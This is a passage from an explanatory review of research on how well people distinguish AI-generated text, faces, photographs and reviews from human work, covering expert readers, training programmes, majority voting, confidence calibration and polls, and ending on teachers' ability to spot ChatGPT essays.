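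Four of the freelancers, who never used language models or did not use them for writing, had a hit rate of 56.7% and a false alarm rate of about 52% on the first batch, so they could barely tell the articles apart. Five others, who worked as editors, writers or teachers and often used language models for writing, had a hit rate of 92.7% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%. Russell and colleagues call these five experts, although nobody had trained them to detect AI text. The experts went on to judge all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Only one of the automatic detectors in the study did as well.

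The non-experts made some of the same mistakes as Jakesch's readers. They took any rare or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines. They also attributed anything neutral in tone to AI, so they misjudged a lot of ordinary journalism.

The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, more than anything else. Sentence structure came up in 36%, often because an article kept listing exactly three things or repeating the pattern "not only ... but also". The experts also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes. They were suspicious of safe, humourless prose, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations in which every speaker sounded like the article. One of them noticed that the models often used certain names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared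 in 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How the experts were chosen

Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly for their scores, though the paper's title suggests that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good detectors. One of the first five freelancers they tested scored almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people with a similar background, all with experience editing AI text, and gave them five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right. Four of those five then scored at least 90% on the full batch of 60 articles and became experts.

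Six of the ten recruits therefore had the right background but didn't qualify. Some of them may have been good judges, because the five screening articles were unusually hard. The true share of people with that background who would qualify could be from about 12% to 74%, so frequent use of AI for writing isn't enough to identify a reliable judge. A school or publisher that wanted one would have to test candidates on texts of known origin.

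The selection also inflates the experts' scores on the first batch, because the researchers had turned away anyone who scored below 90% on it. The other four batches are a fairer test because they contained new articles. In some of these batches, the researchers tried to make the AI articles harder to recognise by having GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles or by using o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the experts' average results and the hit rate of one expert, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day.

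| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Copyeditor's hit rate | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 87% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 93% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 17% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known clues | 74% | 7% | 0% | 0 of 60 |

The five experts were individually right 90% of the time on the 240 articles that were not used to select them, which is strong evidence that their skill was real.

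The average hit rate fell for o1-pro entirely because of the copyeditor. The other four experts had a combined hit rate between 92% and 95% in every batch. The copyeditor had started treating informality as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro used contractions, slang and casual words such as "just" and "actually". Colloquial language had misled the Finnish judges in the same way. No one could have predicted this from the copyeditor's earlier scores, which included a perfect one on Claude's articles.

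For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader using the guide. Four experts still caught at least 87% of these articles. But one of the four became much more suspicious and mislabeled 23% of the human-written articles as AI-generated.

These results come from professionally edited American journalism. A student's essay or a scientific paper might contain fewer clues for an expert, and most people's writing is less polished than a magazine article. In a pilot test with stories from the website Reddit, the non-experts' hit rate rose to 62.5%, but many of the signs they noticed were superficial, such as abbreviations and words in capitals.

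The language models in the experiments date from 2024, so the scores don't show how the same five people would do with those of late 2026. But Zhao and colleagues' statistical model could still separate most of GPT-5's answers from human ones, so there were still differences for a skilled reader to find. The annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* were also highly accurate, in nine languages, so the skill isn't limited to five freelancers reading English.

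### Lasting differences in judging faces

Russell's experts had a lot of practice with AI text. Some people are better than others at judging faces, for reasons that have little to do with experience. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, designed a test to measure these differences. Participants see two faces side by side for a second and a half, one real and one made by an early version of StyleGAN, and choose which is real.

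Of the 250 people who took the test, 100 took it again a week later. Their first and second scores had a correlation of 0.70, so a person's score reflects a fairly stable ability, at least over a week.

Chow and colleagues then found that the best predictor of the scores was object recognition, the ability to tell apart similar things of the same kind. They measured it with invented objects so that nobody could benefit from having seen them before. Self-reported experience with AI did not predict the scores (a correlation of −0.03), and neither did general intelligence in a second group of 250 people (0.08). However, the experience measure was an average of seven questions about things like familiarity with AI and use of image tools, which are very different from editing AI output for a living.

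The researchers conclude that object recognition predicts skill at recognising AI faces better than face recognition does. On the raw scores, the two were almost equal, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.20. The gap widened when the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two abilities, and object recognition was the only significant predictor when they also allowed for measurement error. Even then, it explained 14% to 23% of the differences in people's skill, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

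Good judges may depend less on obvious signs. Chow and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o rate each face on nine cues, including skin, lighting and hair. People generally interpreted the cues correctly in real faces and backwards in AI faces. Most cues, whether helpful or misleading, influenced people with poor object recognition more than people with good object recognition. This finding is tentative because the difference was not statistically significant for any single cue, but it resembles the case of Russell's copyeditor, who relied heavily on one sign.

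The test can't show how these people would judge newer faces, because Chow and colleagues chose an early generator to keep everyone from scoring near the bottom. In a later conference poster, *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition*, Gauthier (2026) used faces from ChatGPT-4o alongside poor-quality webcam photographs and again linked performance to object recognition.

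Super-recognisers, people with exceptional memory for faces, had only a small advantage when James Dunn and colleagues tested them. They averaged 57.3%, against 50.7% for the 89 ordinary participants, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Some of the ordinary participants beat them. *Too good to be true*, the paper by Dunn, White and colleagues, describes those 89 people as unusually motivated. The super-recognisers beat a more typical sample by 15 percentage points, which would put that sample at about 42%.

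Dunn and colleagues also found that AI faces are more average than real ones, and that super-recognisers are sensitive to this difference. The super-recognisers were less likely than other people to take a familiar-looking face for a real one.

Skill at spotting AI-generated faces may not help with other media. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* concludes that the skill doesn't carry over to voices.

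### Training people to recognise AI faces

In a study by Clark and colleagues, short lessons did little to help readers tell machine-generated text from human writing. Training people to spot machine-generated faces has produced larger gains, particularly in experiments published in 2025 and 2026.

Researchers at first taught people to look for flaws. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave participants about five minutes of instruction. They pointed out mistakes in six AI faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and skin, then gave participants ten practice faces with the answers. The test faces came from StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator that Dunn and colleagues had used. Trained super-recognisers had a hit rate of 64%, compared with 41% for untrained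 ones. Among ordinary participants, the hit rate was 51% with training and 31% without.

Training raised super-recognisers' hit rate without making them more likely to mistake real faces for generated ones. Their average d′, a measure of discrimination on which 0 is chance, was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it, and the reported averages imply a false alarm rate of roughly 37% in both cases. Ordinary participants' d′ was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, so training only raised their performance from below chance to about chance.

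Gray and colleagues compared trained people with separate untrained groups, so they can't say how much any individual improved. They also tested people only right after the lesson. Earlier attempts to teach people to spot flaws had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe one, by Bray and colleagues, in which people given any of three kinds of training were about 60% accurate, not significantly better than the 51% of an untrained group.

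Teaching people to look for flaws in AI-generated faces has a weakness because generators make fewer visible mistakes than they used to and a fraudster can discard any picture that has one, as Amy Dawel of the Australian National University (ANU) explains in ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). Two newer training programmes focus instead on the overall impression a face makes.

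In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (2024), Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman tested a training programme called DISCERN-AI on 661 people in four experiments. It combines instructions with practice on examples and takes 15 to 20 minutes. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), trainees learn that proportionate, familiar faces are more likely to be AI-generated and memorable ones more likely to be real. They also learn to be wary of highly polished pictures and to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help distinguish real faces from AI ones.

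Training raised people's accuracy from below half to above half, with more hits and fewer false alarms. A shortened version still had an effect in a surprise test 20 days later, which is the best evidence so far that the effects of face training last. But software that used the same cues reached 94% accuracy, so trained people were still missing much of the information they contained.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants rated faces on how distinctive, memorable, proportional, symmetrical, attractive and expressive they were. The researchers explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues) that each of the roughly 100 faces was labelled AI or human, but participants had to work out for themselves which qualities went with which label.

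Before training, participants who had to pick the one AI face out of three were right 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Afterwards they were right 80% of the time on faces they hadn't seen before. By the standard theory, that is equivalent to an unbiased judge improving from about 55% to 79% on single faces. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. Dawel and colleagues also gave a control group the test twice without training, to rule out improvement from repetition alone. A team in Canada obtained equally strong results, and the training worked as well online as in person.

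This is the largest gain in any of these experiments, but the focus on overall impressions may not explain it. The comparison with Gray's lesson isn't fair because Dawel's participants needed about an hour and studied about 100 labelled faces, while Gray's had five minutes, six annotated examples and ten practice faces. An experiment would have to give both kinds of lesson equal time and practice to show how much the choice of cues matters. Dawel and colleagues also don't yet know how long the benefit lasts, or whether it extends to children and older adults.

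### Combining several people's judgments

It is also possible to get better answers without making anyone a better judge, by asking several people and taking a majority vote. Suppose five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if exactly three, exactly four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

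The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to choose which three or which four judges are right. Five people who are each wrong one time in ten would therefore be wrong as a group less than one time in a hundred. The same calculation gives very different results for weaker judges:

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
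| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | over 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

Majority voting improves accuracy only if the voters are usually right. Readers took 65.7% of Jakesch's tuned texts for human, so a majority of five such readers would be expected to do worse, accepting about 78% of them.

The calculation also depends on the judges making different mistakes. If all five relied on the same clue, they would all be wrong about the same texts, and asking five would be no better than asking one. Russell's experts seem to have been close to independent. Based on each expert's hit and false alarm rates in each batch, the majority would have misjudged about 1.3 of the 300 articles if the errors were independent, and it misjudged one. A single error can't prove independence, but the experts may have been independent because they looked for different clues.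 One watched for names, two for grammar and lists of three, one for the flow of the argument and one for unnatural quotations. The copyeditor's failure on o1-pro did little damage because the other four were looking at other things.

Results for faces are mixed. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and Cartledge in which combining judgments improved accuracy, and work by Dunn and colleagues in which it didn't help ordinary participants. Dunn's ordinary participants were right barely more than half the time, as the table shows, which may be why a vote did no better than individual judgments. Averaging did help Mai's listeners, who were already better than chance.

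Expert panels are also slow. A panel of five took around half an hour of reading time per article and cost $10, since Russell and colleagues paid $2 for each judgment. That may be reasonable before a serious accusation, but nobody could check a busy online forum this way.

### Whether a learned cue survives the next generator

Some cues are less reliable when the text comes from a different model. One of Russell's experts relied heavily on overused words and had never used Claude. On Claude's articles, this expert's hit rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Three other experts who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles, so people can apply their skill to an unfamiliar model if they know more cues than overused words.

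The names Emily and Sarah also stopped being useful clues, because o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. But when Russell and colleagues told it to avoid the known clues, it gave those people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more often than human journalists do, and the experts noticed. Attentive readers can sometimes find new clues when the ones on a printed list of warning signs stop working.

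A few cues have lasted longer. Grammatical mistakes pointed to a human writer in Jakesch's experiments and also in Russell's, which used much more advanced models. But mistakes are a poor reason to trust a text, since anyone can ask a model to add some. Judges also make the opposite error. When the experts wrongly accused a human author, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

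Averageness in AI-generated faces should outlast visible flaws because it results from how generators work. Scientific American explains that generators build a new face from patterns shared by the many faces they have learned from, which tends to produce a typical face. The cue persisted through at least one upgrade, from the StyleGAN2 faces in DISCERN-AI to the StyleGAN3 faces in Dawel's training. In both, the AI faces were more proportionate and less memorable than real ones.

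However, both generators belong to the same family. In the June 2026 experiment with diffusion-made faces, participants rated the generated faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones. If that holds for other diffusion models, someone who has learned that a distinctive face is probably real would do worse on them than someone with no training. Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that the clues may change from one generator to another and suggest updating the training pictures, but they don't yet have evidence that this works. It would also require labelled examples from the generator a fraudster is using, and the person looking at a suspicious profile picture rarely knows which generator that is.

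## How confident are people, and is their confidence justified?

People who try to tell machine work from human work tend to be more confident than accurate. In two recent experiments, one on product reviews and one on photographs, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by at least 16 points. It is less clear whether people are more accurate when they feel more confident. In some experiments they were no more accurate when they felt sure, or were even less accurate, while in another their most confident answers were much more accurate than the rest.

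### Deepfake videos and product reviews

*Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) is an early report of overconfidence, based on an experiment with deepfake videos. According to Mindwise's psychology blog article *So you think you can tell…*, participants rated their skill quite highly, although accuracy in experiments of this kind is often close to chance. The article adds that this mismatch is especially consistent for realistic generated faces. Deepfakes have changed a great deal since 2021, so newer experiments are a better guide to how well people detect them now.

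In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods and had OpenAI's o1 write 25 fake ones. To make the fakes convincing, they studied how real customers write, then told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They recruited 300 UK adults who matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 288. Each participant imagined working in Amazon's quality assurance department, judged all 50 reviews and rated their confidence in each judgement.

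Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the fake reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. The margin of error is about one point, so people did little better than guess on these 50 reviews.

Participants' average confidence was 67, apparently on a scale up to 100. If 67 means a 67% chance of being right, they were overconfident by 16 points. If 0 meant a pure guess and 100 meant certainty, 67 corresponds to a chance of about 83%, and they were overconfident by 33 points.

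Meng and colleagues also found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy. This is weaker evidence about people's self-knowledge than it seems, because the comparison appears to be between people who hardly differed in skill. If all 288 participants had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about seven points, and the actual one was eight. Confident participants could hardly do better than hesitant ones when nearly everyone was guessing. The result also doesn't show whether each person was right more often on the reviews they felt surer about.

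Participants' confidence fell by about three points over the 50 reviews, although nobody told them whether they were right. Perhaps they noticed that the task was harder than they had expected. Their accuracy rose slightly and levelled off at about 51.5%. Even so, they finished about 14 points overconfident on the more lenient reading of the scale.

### The Czech experiment

Milička and colleagues tested whether feedback could improve people's accuracy and their sense of when they were right. Their 254 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, and most had university degrees. Each compared 17 pairs of passages drawn at random from a collection of 672, plus three pairs included to check attention. In each pair, one passage came from a human text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants chose the passage that was easier to read, then the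 one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. After each pair of passages, people in one group saw which passage a human had written and what share of their answers had been right so far. The other group saw only their overall results at the end.

| Group | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Average confidence (1 to 7) | Change in the odds of being right for each extra point of confidence |
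|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 55.4% | 52.0% to 58.7% | 4.3 | −13% |
| Feedback | 65.1% | 62.4% to 67.8% | 4.2 | +9% |

The odds in the last column are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, adjusted for other influences such as age and the style of the passages. People who got no feedback made more mistakes when they felt surer, while those who got feedback seem to have made fewer. However, the 9% increase in the feedback group's odds was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), so it is only weak evidence that their confidence had become a useful guide. There is much stronger evidence that feedback stopped people from making more mistakes when they felt surer, because the difference between the two groups' trends is about three times its standard error and so is very unlikely to be due to chance.

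People who got feedback also improved during the session, while the other group didn't. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, which would take a typical reader from just over half right at the start to about three-quarters at the end.

Part of the reason is that feedback exposed a mistaken belief about readability. Participants tended to assume the easier passage was the human one, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so anyone who always followed that rule would have been right only about 30% of the time. Readers probably feel surest when one passage is much easier than the other, and under this rule those may be the pairs they get wrong.

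Feedback weakened readers' tendency to take the easier passage for the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when readers found the human passage easier as when they found GPT-4o's easier, compared with 3.4 times as high with feedback.

Confident readers without feedback still made more mistakes after the researchers controlled for which passage they found easier, so readability can't be the whole explanation. These readers also expected AI to write formal, closely connected prose with many nouns and few verbs. They did well on pairs that matched this expectation and badly on pairs that didn't. Four of the eight style measures in the analysis affected the accuracy of readers without feedback, while only one affected the accuracy of readers with it.

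Feedback didn't make people less confident. Average confidence was almost the same with and without it, and showed no clear trend during the session in either group. People who received feedback were about as accurate as the other group on their less confident answers, and the improvement came in answers they rated 5 or higher for confidence. They therefore mainly learned to be right when they felt sure, although the paper's title suggests that people can "at least learn when they can't" detect AI text.

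The experiment can't show which part of the feedback helped, because readers saw the correct answer and their success rate together. It also tested them in a single session on one model's output, so we don't know whether their advantage would last a month or extend to another model's prose. Feedback had hardly helped Jakesch and colleagues' readers. Perhaps it helped here because the Czech pairs matched passages on topic and style, which made it easier to see which differences mattered.

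### Photographs as legal evidence

The strongest evidence that people's confidence can be informative comes from Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?* They studied photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as those showing a dented car, a cracked screen or spoiled food. They collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators.

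The 136 adults who completed the experiment had no specialised forensic training. Each judged ten real photographs and ten generated images as "Real", "Synthetic" or "Unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). Excluding "Unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. They recognised 65.4% of the generated images and mistook 35.8% of the real photographs for generated ones, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8.

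Participants recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0 as generated, but only 51% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They could still tell the last two generators' images from real photographs to a small extent (a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4), because they called only 35.8% of real photographs synthetic. With equal numbers of real photographs and images from either generator, they would have been right about 56% to 58% of the time. Tan and colleagues describe the 51% and 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance, but those figures don't take into account how participants judged real photographs.

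Accuracy rose steeply with confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7. The 30% figure may be imprecise, since the average rating was 5.18 and few people can have chosen such low ratings. Still, asking people how sure they were would help anyone who had to rely on their judgments.

Tan and colleagues call this "well-calibrated confidence", which is too generous. They treat a rating of 1 as a 50% chance of being right and a rating of 7 as 100%, with equal steps between. On that scale, participants' average rating of 5.18 equals about 85%. They were right 65% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 20 percentage points.

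The reported calibration error is also 0.20, or 20 points, the same as the average overconfidence. Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two figures can match only if nearly all the gaps are in the same direction. Participants must therefore have been overconfident at practically every confidence level. Even when they were "completely certain", they were wrong 18% of the time.

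Like the invented judge C, these participants had good resolution but poor calibration. Tan and colleagues' phrase makes more sense as a comparison of the participants with the four AI models they tested on the same pictures. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.54, and their most confident answers were less accurate than their less confident ones.

Overall, participants' confidence ratings added only a little information to their answers. The researchers combined each answer with its confidence rating into a single score for how synthetic a picture looked. In a random pair of one generated image and one real photograph, the generated image scored higher 69% of the time. With the answers alone, and ties split evenly, the figure would have been about 65%.

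The mix of generators may also have made people's confidence look more informative than it would be against a careful forger. If images from Qwen-Image-Plus had obvious faults, participants would have been confident and right about them, and that alone would link confidence to accuracy. Someone trying to get a refund with a fake image would choose one of the better generators. To test whether confidence still predicts accuracy in that case, researchers would have to compare sure and unsure answers about images from a single strong generator.

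Participants chose "Unsure" in only 146 of 2,720 answers (5.4%), although more than a third of their other answers were wrong. About 64% of the "Unsure" answers were about real photographs, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to reject real evidence.

Taking longer didn't help either. The fastest fifth of answers (median 12 seconds) were 72% correct, while the slowest fifth (median about two minutes) were 61% correct, probably because people spent longest on the hardest pictures. The Czech readers also answered faster when they felt surer, but without feedback they were least accurate when they felt surest. Quick, confident judgments can therefore be more or less accurate than others, depending on whether people are relying on cues that work.

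### Confidence in one's ability in general

Participants in experiments say how sure they are of one answer about one item, while poll respondents say how well they could tell AI content from human work in general. Many poll respondents doubt their ability to do so.

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for the Pew Research Center report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had made pictures, videos and text. Another 35% were somewhat confident, and 53% were not too or not at all confident. Yet 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell.

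Other polls found more confidence. In 2025, the polling company Verasight asked about text, images and video in *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* and about video alone in *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*.

| Poll | Date | Material | More than somewhat confident | Somewhat confident | Less than somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
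| Kennedy and colleagues | June 2025 | Pictures, videos and text | 12% | 35% | 53% |
| Verasight | July to August 2025 | Text, images or video | 16% | 41% | 34% |
| Verasight | November 2025 | Video | 45% | 26% | 29% |

In the second poll, another 10% were not sure. The results look contradictory partly because "somewhat confident" can count as confidence or as doubt. Verasight's headline figures of 57% and 71% count it as confidence. Counted the same way, 47% of Pew's respondents were confident. The answer options also differed. Of the three polls, only Verasight's November one offered "fairly confident", a mild answer that 34% picked. The rise from 57% to 71% therefore doesn't show that Americans became more confident during 2025, especially since the second question was only about video.

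Similarly, 59% of the more than a thousand Americans in a YouGov poll were confident they could distinguish AI content from real content, and 41% were not, according to ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*. Most of the confident respondents were only "somewhat" confident. Among liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, no more than 11% were "very confident". *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports that confidence was lower in a CNET survey, where 44% of US adults who use social media were confident they could tell.

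None of these figures shows whether people are overconfident, because the pollsters didn't test anyone. "Somewhat confident" doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so someone who chose it expecting to be right 60% of the time might have judged their ability correctly. The 53% of Pew's respondents who doubted themselves may have been realistic, since people score close to chance in many experiments.

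In the YouGov poll, confidence was higher among Generation Z (72%) than baby boomers (53%), and higher among men (63%) than women (54%). Younger people were slightly more accurate in Meng and colleagues' experiment, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy there and about 4% in the survey by Cooke and colleagues. Young people therefore have some grounds for greater confidence, though probably not for a gap of 19 points. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Milička and colleagues found that men were more accurate than women, so these two experiments don't support men's greater confidence.

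One poll did include a test, the four headshots mentioned earlier. The Yale Youth Poll surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, 2,008 of them aged 18 to 34 (*What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI*, 2026). A majority were highly confident that they could identify AI images and videos, and young voters overwhelmingly so, according to Dozier (*Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect*, 2026).

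Dozier concludes from the test that young people are overconfident. If the 80% who identified the AI images only half the time are those who recognised at most one of the two AI headshots, guessing would have put about 75% of people in that group. Young people as a group therefore seem to have done no better than guessing on these faces, which contrasts with their confidence. But the poll asked about images and videos in general, and two unusually convincing portraits are a narrow test of that.

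People's estimates of their total score may be more realistic than their confidence in single answers. Xue and colleagues' participants expected, on average, almost exactly the score they got, whereas Meng's and Tan's participants were at least 16 points too confident when they rated each answer. The experiments used different people and material, so the comparison is only suggestive. Someone could plausibly feel fairly sure about each picture, though, and still realise that some of those judgments must be wrong.

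### Why confidence and accuracy differ

Lack of feedback is the best-supported explanation for the Czech results, because Milička and colleagues varied only the feedback. It also helps explain why Meng's participants stayed overconfident through 50 reviews, and why Tan's were no more accurate on their last five pictures than on their first five. In everyday life, few people ever learn whether a review or a photograph was AI-generated. The same may apply to teachers marking essays. A study cited by Milička and colleagues found that both novice and experienced teachers were overconfident.

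The feedback that people do get is misleading, because they notice the AI content that looks wrong but never find out about the content that fooled them. This can lead them to think they catch nearly all of it. Dozier suggests that the many cheaply made, outlandish AI videos on social media also encourage the idea that AI video is still easy to recognise. In one survey, 61% of Americans said they came across content they couldn't classify several times a week. ZINE argues that the true number of encounters is probably higher, since people can report only the occasions on which they became suspicious.

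However, a lack of feedback doesn't explain why people feel confident. Without information about their performance, they could just as well assume they were guessing. They feel confident because they notice things that seem to be evidence. Mindwise suggests that confidence may reflect how convincing a cue feels rather than how informative it is. If so, people with mistaken ideas about AI should be most confident when an item closely fits those ideas, and so should make confident errors. This would explain why Czech readers who rated their confidence at 7 scored below chance.

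Cues misled people in both of the other experiments. Meng's participants were more likely to call a review fake when it had a high star rating, whether it was fake or real. This didn't help them, because the real reviews had slightly higher ratings on average (4.4 stars against 3.9).

Tan's participants wrongly rejected 51% of the real receipts, a higher share than in any other category. They often pointed to creases, warped paper or uneven alignment, which are all normal in a photograph of a receipt. Russell and colleagues' non-experts made the same kind of mistake by treating any "fancy" word as a sign of AI.

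Other cues in Tan's experiment helped participants identify generated images. One participant rejected a generated picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together. All four AI models had judged it real with high confidence. Such cues, together with visible faults in images from the weaker generators, may explain why more confident answers were more accurate in this experiment but not in the Czech group without feedback.

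The cues people rely on may also be going out of date. In the CNET survey, 60% of social media users said they looked for visual signs such as distorted hands, odd lighting or strange backgrounds. O'Rourke reports that only 25% searched for the picture elsewhere online and 5% used detection software. A viewer who finds nothing wrong with the hands may become more confident that a picture is real, even if its generator rarely gets hands wrong.

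Overconfidence also depends on the difficulty of the task. Psychologists have long observed a hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. This happens because people's confidence changes less than their accuracy when a task gets harder. The table compares the experiments on the assumption that the bottom of each confidence scale means a pure guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

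| Participants | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 51% | 83% | 33 points |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | 55% | 78% | 22 points |
| Tan and colleagues | 65% | 85% | 20 points |
| Milička and colleagues, feedback | 65% | 77% | 12 points |

Accuracy ranges from 51% to 65% across the four groups, but confidence doesn't rise with it, so overconfidence is greatest where people did worst. The hard–easy effect predicts this pattern, but four groups with different scales and materials can't establish it. The estimates of overconfidence also depend heavily on assuming that the lowest rating means guessing, and only Tan and colleagues labelled it that way. If the lowest rating on the other scales means a 0% chance of being right, Meng's participants were 16 points overconfident, the Czech readers without feedback were not overconfident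 on average, and those with feedback were about 12 points underconfident.

Some of the overconfidence in experiments on very convincing fakes arises because nobody can do well on them. When the lowest possible confidence rating is 50%, people who are guessing can't be underconfident on average, and any rating above the minimum counts as overconfidence.

This explanation accounts for average overconfidence, but not for the Czech readers who made more mistakes when they felt surer. If they had just been too confident in general, their surest answers should have been at least as accurate as the others, so only mistaken cues explain that result.

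A fourth explanation, the Dunning–Kruger effect, concerns who is most overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises the original studies of logical reasoning, grammar and humour, in which the people who did worst overestimated themselves most and those who did best slightly underestimated their standing. Dunning and Kruger argued that doing a task well takes the same skills as recognising good work, so the least skilled can't see their own mistakes. Koch notes that researchers still dispute how to measure and interpret the effect.

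The statistical objection is that luck can produce the same pattern. Among Xue and colleagues' participants, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their scores by 14 points and the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by 18. If everyone had the same skill, enough to get 63% right in the long run, and expected to get 62%, the unluckiest quarter would still average about 49% and the luckiest about 77%. The bottom quarter would then seem to overestimate themselves by 13 points and the top quarter to underestimate themselves by 15.

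The actual scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, while luck alone would produce only 11, so people did differ somewhat in skill. Squaring these figures gives variances of 196 and 121. The remaining 75, or about 38% of the total variance, reflects real differences in skill. If the overall average was about 63%, the lowest quarter's 45% was 18 points below it, but only about 38% of that shortfall, or seven points, reflects lower skill. Their true ability was then about 56%, and their expectation of 59% was only about three points too high. By the same calculation, the top quarter had a true ability of about 70% and underestimated it by about six points.

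These figures are rough. Researchers could get better ones by sorting people by their scores on half the videos, then comparing the scores they expected with their actual scores on the other half. People who were merely unlucky on the first half would do better on the second, so any remaining overestimation would be real.

Luck explains much of the contrast between low and high scorers, but not the average overconfidence of Meng's and Tan's participants, because good and bad luck largely cancel out in groups that large.

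## What follows for teachers, examiners and reviewers?

Teachers, examiners and reviewers are usually not much better than other people at recognising AI text. If they accused everyone whose work looked machine-made to them, most of their accusations would be false. The best automatic detectors now do far better than a typical reader on text written entirely by an AI model, but they have more trouble when a person and a model have both worked on it.

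### Teachers and examiners

*Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 89 trainee teachers at a German university judged four argumentative essays in English. Two were by 11th-grade students in Germany or Switzerland who spoke English as a foreign language, and two were by ChatGPT. Each pair contained a weak essay and a good one. To get this difference, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write at two levels of an official marking scale. In the second experiment, 200 experienced teachers, all native English speakers, judged the same two ChatGPT essays alongside student essays drawn at random from a large collection. The d′ values below are calculated from the group percentages.

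| Judges | Essays | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | All | 45% | 46% | 0.0 |
| Experienced teachers | All | 38% | 27% | 0.3 |
| Experienced teachers | Weak | 11% | 17% | −0.3 |
| Experienced teachers | Good | 65% | 37% | 0.7 |

The trainees couldn't tell AI essays from student essays. The experienced teachers had some success with good essays, but they seem to have treated quality as a sign of AI. They attributed half of the good essays to AI but only 14% of the weak ones, and they wrongly suspected good student writers more than twice as often as weak ones. A student could have escaped suspicion by asking ChatGPT for a mediocre essay. However, every teacher saw the same two ChatGPT essays, so the hit rates of 11% for the weak one and 65% for the good one each depend on a single text.

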